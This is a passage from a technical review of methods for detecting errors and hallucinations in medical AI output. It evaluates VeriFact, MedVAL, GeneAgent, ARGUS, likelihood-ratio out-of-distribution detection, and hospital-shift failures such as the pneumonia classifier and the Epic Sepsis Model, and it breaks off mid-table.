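1. Split the summary into sentences or into atomic claims, which are simple statements with one subject, one relation and one object.
2. Split the patient's notes in the same way and store the pieces in a searchable database.
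3. For each claim, retrieve up to 50 pieces of the record that resemble it in meaning or wording.
4. Ask a language model to judge the claim as supported, not supported or not addressed, and to give a reason.

"Not supported" covers claims that the record contradicts and claims that it supports only in part, so the label does not identify contradictions.

Each step can introduce errors. In one case, a summary listed several tests and then several diseases they had ruled out, and the splitter produced the claim that an ultrasound of the heart showed no infection around the eyes. Splitting by sentence avoids this, but 19.8% of the sentences from doctors' own summaries were fragments, instructions or other text that nobody could judge true or false. In step 3, accuracy was still rising at 50 retrieved pieces, the most the researchers' hardware allowed. Some claims may therefore have been marked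 "not addressed" only because the search missed the evidence.

The final step applied its two negative labels inconsistently. In one summary, VeriFact marked a history of cardiomyopathy as "not supported" and vomiting as "not addressed", although its reason for both was that the retrieved notes did not mention them. The order and dates of the retrieved pieces also made little difference to its verdicts. That is worrying for copied notes, because a judge whose verdicts depend little on dates may not detect that a later note overrules an earlier one.

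The researchers tested the system on records of 100 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-III, a database from one Boston hospital. The language model Llama 3.1 70B wrote a summary of each stay, and the test also included the summaries doctors had written at the time. The same model later split the text into claims and judged them. The summaries yielded 13,290 statements, which 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling. Three clinicians labelled each statement, and the majority label became the reference.

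For the model-written summaries, the results were as follows. The middle column is an estimate from the published figures:

| Unit | Two clinicians agree with each other | One clinician agrees with the majority | VeriFact agrees with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic claims | 88.5% | about 94% | 88.8% |
| Sentences | 84.7% | about 92% | 92.7% |

Chung and colleagues compare the first and last columns and suggest that VeriFact exceeds the average clinician. The comparison is unfair to the clinicians, because they were compared with each other in pairs, while VeriFact was compared with the majority. When one of three clinicians disagrees with the other two, two of the three pairs disagree, but only one clinician departs from the majority. Clinicians therefore disagree with the majority about half as often as they disagree with each other. This estimate is somewhat too favourable to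 them, because each clinician's own vote counts towards the majority. Even so, VeriFact seems to match clinicians on sentences and fall short of them on atomic claims.

High agreement is also easier to reach when most statements are supported. Judging from the published figures, all three clinicians accepted roughly four in five of the model-written statements. A checker that labelled every statement supported would agree with them at least that often but detect no errors. The clinicians' labels are least reliable for the statements that matter most, since pairs of clinicians agreed only about a third of the time when at least one clinician chose "not supported".

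VeriFact did worse on the doctors' summaries. Even with the two negative labels merged, it agreed with the majority on only 79.2% of atomic claims and 78.5% of sentences. The doctors had used ward notes, clinic notes and conversations that MIMIC-III does not contain. Chung and colleagues expect a similar drop in agreement if doctors edit an AI-written draft and add information from elsewhere.

VeriFact uses general-purpose language models without fine-tuning, so it needs no retraining for a new hospital. Chung and colleagues argue that it should therefore perform similarly on other hospitals' records. They did not test this, and the documentation for their data set, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (2026), states that using records from a single hospital may limit how far the findings generalise. The current release contains 13,070 statements and verdicts from nine judge models, so other researchers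 can at least test how much the results depend on the judge model.

Speed is a strong reason to use language models as judges. *Artificial Authority*, a review, describes a study by Croxford and colleagues in which a language model rated summaries of health records in 22 seconds each, while physicians took about 10 minutes. The model's ratings agreed well with the physicians' (intraclass correlation 0.818). But it rated whole summaries on nine qualities, including organisation and thoroughness, so the result does not show how well it detects individual false claims.

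### Training a checker without expert labels

VeriFact relies on general-purpose models as they are. Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025), in *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, instead train a model to compare an output with its input and grade the risk from 1 (none) to 4 (high). Their method, MedVAL, creates its own training labels:

1. GPT-4o takes an input, such as a radiology report, and produces a clean output and a damaged one. A random setting *δ* of 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1 determines how serious the planted errors should be.
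2. GPT-4o grades both outputs on the same scale.
3. A filter keeps the pair if the grades are close enough to the intended damage.
4. The researchers fine-tune a model on the remaining outputs and grades.

If *v_c* is the grade of the clean output and *v_d* the grade of the damaged one, the filter computes

$$M = 1 - \frac{v_c^2 + (v_d - \delta)^2 + (v_d - v_c - \delta)^2}{6}$$

and keeps pairs with *M* of at least 0.9. Suppose *δ* is 1, but GPT-4o gives the damaged output 0.33 and the clean one 0. Then *M* is 0.85, and the filter drops the pair. If *δ* is 0.67 and the grades are the same, *M* is 0.96, and the pair stays. The filter thus accepts a disagreement of one level, even between 0.33, which counts as safe, and 0.67, which counts as unsafe. It also cannot remove errors that GPT-4o consistently misjudges, because GPT-4o both plants and grades them.

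Filtering the training set from 2,000 examples to 1,131 still helped, raising the F1 of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, from 0.334 to 0.429.

Twelve physicians then graded 840 outputs from six tasks, three of which the researchers had left out of training. The table gives F1 before and after training, averaged over the four risk levels, for GPT-4o and for Qwen3-4B, the best of the small models:

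| Task | In training? | GPT-4o | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question about a medication | Yes | 0.598 → 0.695 | 0.357 → 0.557 |
| Shorten a patient's message to one question | Yes | 0.360 → 0.361 | 0.299 → 0.374 |
| Summarise the findings of a chest X-ray report | Yes | 0.519 → 0.564 | 0.530 → 0.562 |
| Rewrite a radiologist's conclusion for patients | No | 0.587 → 0.605 | 0.390 → 0.537 |
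| Translate a hospital course into Spanish | No | 0.439 → 0.483 | 0.364 → 0.424 |
| Summarise a doctor–patient conversation | No | 0.618 → 0.673 | 0.552 → 0.490 |

The low scores on patients' messages may partly reflect the labels, since physicians agreed least on that task.

Aali and colleagues report average relative gains of 84% on the held-out tasks and 65% on the others, but models that started near zero inflate these figures. Llama-3.2-3B, for example, went from 0.096 to 0.429 on the radiology rewriting task, a gain of 347%. The average absolute gain over the five trained models was about 0.13 on both sets of tasks. Without the two Llama models, which had the weakest starting scores, it was 0.04 on held-out tasks and 0.07 on the others. Two of the 15 held-out results got worse, those for Qwen3-4B on conversations and GPT-4o mini on Spanish translation.

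This is still some of the better evidence that a trained medical detector can work on new tasks with its weights frozen. The radiology rewriting task is the least convincing part, because the training data included a very similar task, rewriting the findings of X-ray reports for patients. The translation and conversation tasks differ more from the training tasks.

The use of planted errors is another limitation. The researchers planted errors in the test outputs with the same instructions they used in training, although the models often departed from those instructions and made mistakes of their own. Aali and colleagues acknowledge that a detector could learn the style of the planted errors, and reply that physicians supplied all the test labels. But accurate labels do not make planted errors resemble natural ones. On MEDEC, an outside benchmark that also consists of medical text with inserted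 errors, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 58.0% to 63.3% and GPT-4o mini's from 53.3% to 54.4%.

The most relevant result for a hospital may be how well the models distinguish safe from unsafe outputs, which is a simpler task. Training raised the average F1 on this task from 0.66 to 0.83, but GPT-4o's did not improve. After training, GPT-4o caught 79.2% of unsafe outputs, down from 83.5%, while its false-alarm rate fell from 13.9% to 9.4%. Judging by the published accuracies, about 56% of the test outputs were unsafe. At that rate, 91% of the trained GPT-4o's warnings would be right. If 5% of a hospital's outputs were unsafe, 31% of the warnings would be right.

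MedVAL checks an output against one input, and the longest inputs in the test averaged about 1,500 tokens. It has no step for searching a long record, so a hospital would have to retrieve the relevant notes before using it to check a summary of a whole hospital stay. Aali and colleagues leave reasoning over the tables in health records to future work.

### Marking the exact words

A doctor correcting a summary would benefit most from a detector that marks which words are wrong. Hegselmann and colleagues tested this kind of detection in 2024 on their 100 doctor-written summaries and on 100 that language models had generated from the notes of 20 hospital stays. They compared GPT-4 with a method that used MedCAT, a program that recognises medical terms, to flag any term in the summary that was missing from the notes. Both methods earned credit for flagging text that only partly overlapped a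 passage marked as an error.

| Detector | Doctor-written: found / precision | Generated: found / precision |
|---|---|---|
| MedCAT | 16% / 7% | 20% / 3% |
| GPT-4 | 21% / 20% | 22% / 13% |

GPT-4 and MedCAT both did badly, though current models would probably do better than GPT-4. GPT-4 found a similar share of the hallucinations in both sets, but its precision was lower on the generated summaries, probably because these contained fewer than half as many hallucinations (114 compared with 286). MedCAT has a more basic limitation, since many hallucinations are not medical terms. For example, one model described a patient's pneumonia as "mild" without any support in the notes. The task was also hard for people. Only 59% of the annotations on the generated summaries came from both annotators independently.

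A detector this inaccurate can still help a model revise its own text. Kuthpadi Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, used MedCAT and a language-model detector to mark suspect passages in summaries by Llama-3.1-8B. The model then revised the passages, and the cycle repeated until the detector found nothing more or a limit was reached. The instructions told the model to keep a marked passage if the notes supported it, so a false alarm need not do much harm. Clinicians who did not know which method had produced each summary counted the remaining hallucinations:

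| Method | Hallucinations |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no revision | 29 |
| Revision without a detector | 31 |
| Revision with MedCAT | 25 |
| Revision with the language-model detector | 22 |

In the paper's analysis, the two detectors reduce hallucinations by 19% and 29% relative to revision without a detector, which was slightly worse than no revision. Compared with a single attempt without revision, the reductions are 14% and 24%, and the abstract reports the 24% figure. The test uses Hegselmann and colleagues' set of 20 hospital stays, so the difference between the two detectors amounts to three hallucinations.

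The researchers also used pairs of original and revised summaries to train the model to prefer the revised version. With MedCAT as the detector, this cut hallucinations to 15. Unsupported statements fell from 21 to 7, while contradictions stayed at 8. MedCAT looks for terms that are missing from the notes, so it can easily miss a sentence that uses the right terms to make the wrong claim. The model may have picked up this weakness in training.

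Fine-tuning on doctors' own summaries instead raised the count to 57. Those summaries contain details that can be true but are missing from the accompanying notes, so the model probably learned to add details that the notes don't support. Hegselmann and colleagues had already found that removing unsupported details from 100 training summaries reduced hallucinations in Llama 2 from 2.60 to 1.55 per summary.

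Kuthpadi Seethakantha and colleagues tested their language-model detector only on discharge instructions and left other types of note to future work. The detector may need new rules for those, because it accepts general advice that is missing from the notes, such as "Please take your medications as prescribed". Accepting such advice makes sense in a letter to a patient but could hide an error in a medication list.

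### Tables and unfamiliar patients

For coded tables, a checker can turn a claim into a database query. To check "the patient has never had a heart attack", it would search the diagnosis table for the relevant codes. The language model that writes the query needs only the claim and the column names, and the hospital can run the query on its own computers. *DOSSIER: Fact Checking in Electronic Health Records while Preserving Patient Privacy* describes a system that checks claims without sharing any patient's records with a language model. The system was more accurate than five baselines on a large collection of medical records.

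A query can run without an error message and still give the wrong answer. If a search for a heart attack in a patient's record finds nothing, the patient may never have had one, the event may appear only in the notes, or the query may have used the wrong code. A checker should therefore show the query along with the verdict. Coded records written by a model need two checks. Software can easily confirm that a diagnosis code exists, but confirming that it applies to the patient requires the notes or test results.

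Detectors that use hidden states can learn to recognise the format of a table instead of the errors, as happened with JSON in RAGTruth.

Another approach, called unfamiliar-input or out-of-distribution detection, is to check whether the input itself is unusual. This matters for records because a model can be very confident about impossible values. Suppose a model estimates the risk of kidney failure as σ(1.5*c* − 4), where *c* is the patient's creatinine in milligrams per decilitre. For a normal value of 1, the risk is 8%. If a laboratory sends the same result in micromoles per litre, *c* becomes 88 and the risk is almost exactly 100%. The entropy of this prediction is close to 0, so a detector based on uncertainty would not flag it.

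A detector that measures distance from the training data would catch the error at once. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how the values usually vary together:

$$D(\mathbf{x}) = \sqrt{(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})^{\top}\boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1}(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})}$$

Here **x** is the patient's list of values, **μ** holds the averages in the training data, and **Σ** records how much the values vary and how closely they are related. Haemoglobin and haematocrit, two measures of red blood cells, normally rise and fall together. If their correlation is 0.9, a patient two standard deviations above average on both has a distance of 2.1, while a patient two above on one and two below on the other has a distance of 8.9. Neither of the second patient's values is remarkable alone, but the combination may well be a recording error.

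Records also have gaps, which a distance measure has to handle. If software replaces every missing test result with the average, a patient with almost no data will look typical. Keeping a separate marker for each missing result avoids this, but the detector may then react to which tests a hospital usually orders. Differences in test ordering can also cause prediction models to fail at new hospitals.

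An unfamiliar-input score is calculated from the patient's data, so a true and a false sentence about the same patient get the same score. Using it to check summaries could mean rejecting an accurate summary of a very unusual patient or overlooking an unprescribed drug in the summary of a typical one. A hospital can use the score to detect when a model or detector is working outside its training data, but it still has to compare the sentences with the record to check them.

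## Detecting errors in output based on genomic data

A patient's record can show a mutation, but not whether it causes disease. Checking genomic output therefore requires evidence from outside the record, and the kind of evidence depends on the model. A checker can compare a language model's statements about genes and variants with public databases. A sequence model takes in DNA, proteins or measurements of gene activity and returns a score, a class or a new sequence, so its output contains no statements to check this way.

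A language model is wrong when it states something that conflicts with established knowledge, such as the wrong chromosome for a gene. A sequence model makes an error when it assigns DNA to the wrong bacterium, or predicts that a mutation has no effect when experiments show that it does. If it generates a new protein, there may be no way to tell whether the design is wrong until a laboratory makes it.

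### How often language models get gene facts wrong

GeneTuring is a set of questions about genes, variants and DNA sequences. *Benchmarking large language models for genomic knowledge with GeneTuring* (Shang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 edition, which has 1,600 questions in 16 groups of 100. The researchers tested ten language-model setups, collected three answers per question from each and graded all 48,000 answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it addressed the question but received no marks, unless it included a statement that the model could not answer.

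Error rates depend heavily on what the model can look up. One task is to convert a gene's database identifier, such as ENSG00000141510, into its usual name, here TP53. GPT-4o got 99% of these conversions wrong from memory and 99% right with web access. It also gave the wrong chromosome for almost every single nucleotide polymorphism (SNP), a one-letter difference between people's DNA, and web access barely helped. Shang and colleagues suggest that many SNPs are too rare to appear on ordinary web pages. SeqSnap, their version of GPT-4o with access to US government sequence databases, located every SNP correctly.

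In a comparison by Abdelsalam, El-Safty and colleagues (2026) in *GeneGenie*, SeqSnap scored 0 on converting gene names, probably because its tools search for sequences and SNPs but not for gene names. A system gains little from being connected to a good database if it cannot query it for the fact in question.

Abdelsalam and colleagues also ran GeneTuring on six models from 2025 or earlier. Without tools, the best model matched the reference answer exactly on 253 of the 1,600 questions. With databases and software tools, the best score was 1,158. Exact matching marks a correct answer wrong if it has an extra phrase, so 253 is too low. But when two language models were used to grade the answers by meaning, those produced with tools still scored more than four points out of ten higher on average.

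Scores for individual tasks can mislead. Even with tools, the median score was 8% on the yes-or-no question of whether a gene codes for a protein. Guessing should score much higher, so the system's wording or the scoring is probably at fault. GeneTuring grades its questions about disease-linked genes by the share of the correct genes that the answer mentions. If only one gene is correct, an answer that names it along with four invented genes gets full marks. This grading penalises omissions and ignores fabrications, which is the opposite of what a study of hallucinations needs.

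The published answers could still help to test detectors. Each question has three answers, so researchers could check the assumption behind semantic entropy that wrong answers vary more than right ones. However, three samples would give only a coarse score.

### GeneAgent

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *GeneAgent*, built a database check into the system that writes the text. GeneAgent takes a set of genes that seem to act together, for example in a tumour, and names the biological process they share:

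1. GPT-4 proposes a name and explains what the genes do.
2. The system turns the name into claims, such as that ERBB2, KRAS and four other genes take part in a particular signalling pathway. It uses the gene names to query databases, then labels each claim as supported, partially supported or refuted.
3. GPT-4 revises the name and the explanation to fit these verdicts, and the system checks both again.
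4. GPT-4 writes the final version using the second set of verdicts.

The procedure resembles VeriFact's check of hospital summaries, but it uses 18 public databases instead of the patient's notes. A database can confirm that a variant causes disease, but not that the patient has the variant. A checker for clinical reports would also have to use the patient's laboratory results. Otherwise, it would approve accurate descriptions of variants that the patient does not have.

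Wang and colleagues ran GeneAgent on 1,106 gene sets, which produced 15,903 claims. Of the claims it could check, it marked 84% as supported, 1% as partially supported and 8% as refuted, and gave no clear verdict on the other 7%. In 794 gene sets, at least one claim lacked full support, and GeneAgent revised its output for 703 of those sets.

Human reviewers checked GeneAgent's verdicts on 132 claims from ten gene sets and judged 92% of the verdicts correct. They compared each verdict only with the evidence GeneAgent had retrieved, so a verdict could count as correct even if that evidence was incomplete. The sample was also unusual because GeneAgent had refuted 21% of the claims in it.

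The effect on the final output was modest. On the largest collection, the average similarity between proposed and reference names rose from 0.689 for GPT-4 alone to 0.705. Across all the sets, the number of names with a similarity above 0.9 rose from 104 to 170. Wang and colleagues found two main causes of the remaining failures. GeneAgent sometimes rejected a correct name because the databases were too limited, and sometimes approved a wrong one because it consulted an unsuitable database.

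### ARGUS

GeneAgent uses a language model to decide whether the evidence supports a claim. In *Unlocking the Regulatory Genome by ARGUS*, Dutta, Obusan and colleagues (2026) use fixed rules instead. ARGUS interprets one-letter variants in the DNA between genes. These variants can affect how well transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on and off, bind to the DNA.

An error in an early prototype led to this design. A prediction model had estimated the probability that the transcription factor SP1 binds at a site as 0.007 with the usual DNA letter and 0.0009 with the variant. The language model interpreting these numbers reported a gain in binding because the ratio was large, but both probabilities were negligible, and the variant's was lower.

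ARGUS now works as follows:

1. A prediction model estimates the probability of binding with each letter.
2. Fixed rules label the result. If only one probability reaches 0.5, the variant creates or destroys binding. If both do, binding becomes stronger or weaker or stays the same. If neither does, there is no confident binding, whatever the ratio.
3. The system searches up to three sources: experiments that measured binding to each version of the DNA, the short patterns that each factor prefers, and a map of regulatory regions.
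4. Further rules decide how each finding bears on the prediction. Only direct experiments can confirm or overturn it.
5. A language model writes a report from the labelled facts.

In an optional version, a language model also chooses which source to search next, but it still cannot change a verdict. The main test used four transcription factors at one variant linked to cancer risk:

| Factor | Probability of binding, usual letter → variant | Experimental evidence | Outcome |
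|---|---|---|---|
| FOXA1 | 0.995 → 0.995 | 15 experiments, significant difference | Prediction overturned |
| KLF6 | 0.596 → 0.915 | None for this variant | No verdict |
| RAD21 | 0.999 → 0.9995 | 5 experiments, no significant difference | No verdict |
| SP1 | 0.9995 → 0.9995 | None for this variant | No verdict |

The SP1 row is puzzling because it concerns the same factor and variant as the prototype's error, yet the probabilities have gone from almost 0 to almost 1, and the paper does not explain why. Fixed rules ensure that the label follows from the probabilities, but not that the probabilities are correct.

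The evidence for ARGUS is also very limited. The evaluation covers only five predictions at two variants, and four of those predictions ended without a verdict. It does not measure whether hallucinations became less frequent. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that the language model could still write something false in the final report. The design does prevent a language model's misreading of a number from becoming the system's verdict.

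### When the database lacks the variant

If a variant is missing from the experimental database or the search fails, ARGUS records the evidence as unavailable and moves on to the next source. If no source settles the question, it gives no verdict. This is safer than labelling the claim false, since perhaps nobody has studied the variant, or letting a language model supply the answer.

Many variants are likely to be missing from annotation databases. In *Boosting GPT Models for Genomics Analysis*, Lu and Cosgun gave language models access to 190 million variant annotations. The human genome has about nine billion possible one-letter changes, so even if every annotation covered a different one, they would cover only about 2%. Computer predictions exist for all nine billion, but one prediction is not independent evidence that another is right.

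The available evidence is also highly uneven across genes, according to *SciHorizon-Gene* (2026). A detector that treats missing evidence as a sign of error will therefore raise most of its false alarms on little-studied genes. If it treats missing evidence as harmless, it will miss most hallucinations about those genes. Either way, its average accuracy could look good if most test questions are about well-studied genes such as TP53.

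### Unfamiliar DNA and the likelihood ratio

Unfamiliar-input detection, which can flag unusual values in health records, can also be used with sequence models. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) studied it for software that identifies bacteria from DNA fragments, which could help diagnose infections. Such software can only choose between the bacteria it was trained to recognize, so it may assign unknown bacteria to a known group with high confidence. By one estimate, 60% to 80% of bacterial sequences belong to unknown bacteria.

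One remedy is to train a second model on DNA from known bacteria and use it to compute how probable each new fragment is. The model gives each letter a probability based on the letters before it. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the fragment's log-likelihood, which should be low for unfamiliar DNA.

In practice this worked poorly, because the log-likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria. A fragment from an unknown bacterium can therefore get a high likelihood just for having a typical mix of letters.

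To correct for this, Ren and colleagues trained a background model on the same DNA after replacing some letters at random. The replacements destroy much of the pattern in each sequence but leave a good deal of its overall composition. The score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \log p_{\theta}(x) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x)$$

Here *p*<sub>θ</sub> is the model of the original DNA and *p*<sub>θ₀</sub> is the background model. A low score means the fragment is probably unfamiliar.

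As a small example, suppose that G and C are common in the training data, so the background model gives each of them a probability of 0.4, and A and T 0.1 each. The main model has also learned that the known bacteria often contain the pattern ATGA. It gives the first A a probability of 0.1 and each of the next three letters 0.5. For GCGC it has learned no pattern, so it uses the same probabilities as the background model. With natural logarithms, the results are:

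| Fragment | Main model | Background model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATGA (familiar pattern) | −4.38 | −7.82 | 3.44 |
| GCGC (no familiar pattern) | −3.67 | −3.67 | 0 |

The main model alone ranks GCGC as the more familiar fragment. Subtracting the background reverses the order.

For the real test, Ren and colleagues trained the models on ten groups of bacteria discovered before 2011, including *Salmonella* and *Staphylococcus*. The unfamiliar fragments came from 60 groups discovered after 2016. Each fragment was 250 letters long. They also tried the method on two pairs of image sets, training on pictures of clothing and testing with handwritten digits, then training on small photographs and testing with house numbers. AUROC here measures how well each method ranks familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones:

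| Method | Clothing / digits | Photographs / house numbers | Known / new bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.089 | 0.095 | 0.626 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.994 | 0.930 | 0.755 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.942 | 0.728 | 0.525 |
| Average of 20 classifiers | 0.857 | 0.946 | 0.695 |
| Classifier trained to spot altered inputs | 0.455 | 0.508 | 0.635 |

The likelihood ratio was the best method for telling new bacteria from known ones by their DNA, but its AUROC of 0.755 is far from reliable. At a threshold that classifies 80% of one group correctly, it misclassifies 47% of the other. It also did worse on new bacteria genetically close to known ones, which are probably the easiest for a classifier to confuse.

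### What carried over from images to DNA

The table shows that a detector suited to images may not suit DNA. Mahalanobis distance was excellent on clothing images but close to chance on bacterial DNA. Ren and colleagues suggest this is because clothing and digits look very different, whereas the new bacteria are scattered among the known ones on the evolutionary tree.

Plain likelihood did so badly on images of clothing that reversing its scores would have made it a good detector, with an AUROC of 0.911. If a developer had reversed the scores for images and kept them reversed for DNA, the AUROC on DNA would have fallen to 0.374, which is worse than guessing.

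Ren and colleagues applied the same method to images and DNA, using the same formula, random replacements, and a pair of models with the same design. They trained new models for each data set, with one type of neural network for images and another for DNA. They also tuned the share of values to replace separately for each data set. A rate of 30% usually worked best for images of clothing and 10% for photographs. This is evidence for the weakest claim of transfer described in the opening section, that a method works again after retraining. GeneAgent and ARGUS did not start from a trained detector for clinical text or images either.

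Tuning normally requires a suitable set of unfamiliar examples, which a laboratory may not have. For DNA, the researchers used bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016. For clothing images, they also tried tuning with training images after altering 2% of the pixels, and the final AUROC was still 0.958. This is encouraging, but clothing and digits are much easier to tell apart than related bacteria.

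Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that the likelihood ratio is a principled method rather than a patch, and that successful detectors compare two data sets and differ mainly in how they construct the second. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) justifies the method statistically, since no other test catches more unfamiliar inputs at the same rate of false alarms when both distributions are known.

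Nobody knows the distribution of undiscovered bacteria, so randomly altered DNA has to stand in for it. The 2025 image method also uses a stand-in, and trains a classifier to estimate the ratio directly. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, a classifier trained to separate normal from altered inputs scored only 0.635 on DNA and below chance on clothing images. The theory supports using a ratio but doesn't show which way of estimating it will work on a new kind of data.

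A fixed threshold is also unreliable, because the score is summed over all the letters. If familiar DNA scores 0.02 per letter on average, a fragment of 250 letters scores 5 and one of 1,000 letters scores 20. A threshold of 10 would flag a typical familiar fragment at 250 letters but pass one at 1,000. Dividing the score by the fragment's length would fix this particular problem.

Chong Wu, who led the study described in MD Anderson's *Study provides comprehensive insights into DNA language models*, explains that the training data, the sequence length and the way researchers summarise a model's internal representation can affect performance as much as switching models. A detector that reads those representations would, like a probe, have to keep these settings the same.

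### Confident errors by sequence models

As with health records, a score that flags unfamiliar inputs can miss errors on familiar ones. The FOXA1 prediction in ARGUS shows why an uncertainty score might miss them too. The prediction model gave both versions of the DNA a binding probability of 0.995, although experiments found a difference between them. The entropy of that prediction is only 0.03, out of a maximum of 0.69 for two outcomes.

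ARGUS warns that a prediction is saturated when both probabilities exceed 0.95, because the model is then too close to its upper limit to register a difference. The warning applied to three of the four factors at the cancer variant, but experiments revealed an error in only one. The warning is therefore more useful as a reason to look for evidence than as an error detector.

Comparing separate models may help more. Dutta and colleagues looked up the same variant in AlphaGenome, another sequence model. The largest predicted change in binding was for FOXA1, which agrees with the experiments. This is a single variant, and ARGUS's verdicts did not use the comparison. As with language models, comparing outputs would also fail whenever both models make the same mistake.

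### Ancestry as a distribution shift

Genomic data sets over-represent people of European ancestry, as Wasi (2026) notes in *Position*, citing earlier work. For a detector, this is partly a covariate shift, since variants that are common in under-represented groups will be rare or missing in its source data. It can also be a concept shift, since a variant found in very few people in a database may really be rare, or may be common in a population that the database under-represents.

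Suppose a database covers 90,000 people of European ancestry and 10,000 of African ancestry. A variant occurs in 5% of the people of African ancestry and in none of the others, so 0.5% of the whole database carries it. If a language model tells a patient of African ancestry that the variant is rare, a checker that uses the overall figure will accept the claim, even though 5% of people with that ancestry carry the variant. The checker needs the figure for the patient's ancestry group, based on enough people to be reliable.

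Gaps in a database can also make warnings less useful for some patients. Suppose 10% of the claims about each patient are hallucinations, and a detector flags any claim it cannot find in the database. It catches all the hallucinations, but the database contains 95% of the correct claims about one group of patients and only 80% of those about another. About 69% of the warnings would be right for the first group and 36% for the second, even with the same detector and threshold in the same hospital.

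Wasi argues for specialised models over general ones, partly on the grounds that a general model's total risk grows with the number of tasks it performs. But his formula compares a general model that does many tasks with a specialised model that does one. A hospital that needs all the tasks would need many specialised models, so the number of tasks would cancel out and the comparison would depend on the error rate for each task. A detector built for one ancestry group could have a lower error rate if there were enough data from that group, but those data are missing for the groups that current databases neglect.

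## What happens when the hospital changes

A detector can lose accuracy at a new hospital even if the type of data stays the same. Two hospitals may both take chest X-rays but use different scanners, treat different patients and write their reports differently. The best-documented failures of this kind are in models that predict disease. They are relevant to hallucination detectors because a trained detector is also a classifier fitted to data from particular hospitals.

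### A pneumonia classifier that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one neural network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept the Indiana images for testing. AUROC here measures how well each network ranked images with pneumonia above images without it:

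| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each of the two networks trained at a single hospital performed significantly worse at the other hospital. Neither network performed significantly worse in Indiana, but the Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few to detect a modest drop.

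Within each hospital, the network trained on both hospitals was about as good as a network trained only on that hospital's images. It scored by far the highest on the pooled images because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without using anything in the lungs, gave an AUROC of 0.861.

A neural network can easily learn such a rule. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify where an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place on the patient to show left and right, but the network could also identify the source from most regions of an image alone. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell ward images from emergency-department images without error. The two departments used machines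 from different manufacturers, and their patients had different rates of pneumonia.

To test whether this shortcut affected diagnosis, the researchers built training sets with the same overall rate of pneumonia but divided the cases differently between the hospitals. With a rate of 5% at each hospital, AUROC was 0.739 on the pooled images and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, AUROC rose to 0.899 on the pooled images and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. A hallucination detector could go wrong in the same way if the model it checks hallucinated more often at one training hospital than at another.

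Current image models also encode where an image came from. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026), a linear classifier applied to the models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each image, identified the correct institution out of 37 for 46.6% of chest X-rays. Always choosing the most common institution would have been correct for 20.3%. The classifier identified the scanner's manufacturer correctly 85.7% of the time, compared with 31.9% for always choosing the most common manufacturer.

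Other kinds of image show the same pattern. In *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026), a classifier identified the hospital for 91.0% of pathology slides, and for 70.9% after the researchers subtracted each hospital's average embedding. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) reports that the site of a brain MRI can still be predicted from a degraded copy of the image, and that patients' recorded characteristics do not explain this.

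A probe on hidden states could pick up which hospital or scanner the data came from, but it won't necessarily do so. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) makes this point about image models in general. It adds that patients at different hospitals or on different scanners can differ in how ill they are, so removing all trace of the source may remove useful information. Zech and colleagues' experiment with altered pneumonia rates is stronger evidence of a shortcut, because performance changed when the hospital became a better or worse predictor of pneumonia.

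### The Epic Sepsis Model

The other well-known case is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the health-record company Epic Systems, which uses health records to estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals were already using the model when *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUROC was 0.63. It raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, and only about 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis.

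Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. The move to a new hospital may not explain the whole gap. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a news release from the University of Michigan's healthcare policy institute (IHPI), one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis differently, using billing codes.

Later studies found that the sepsis model's performance varied widely between hospitals. IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals with more than 800,000 patient encounters. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports that the model's alerts caught only 14.7% of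 sepsis cases within a six-hour window at two county emergency departments.

Epic released a new version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 encounters at four US health systems:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
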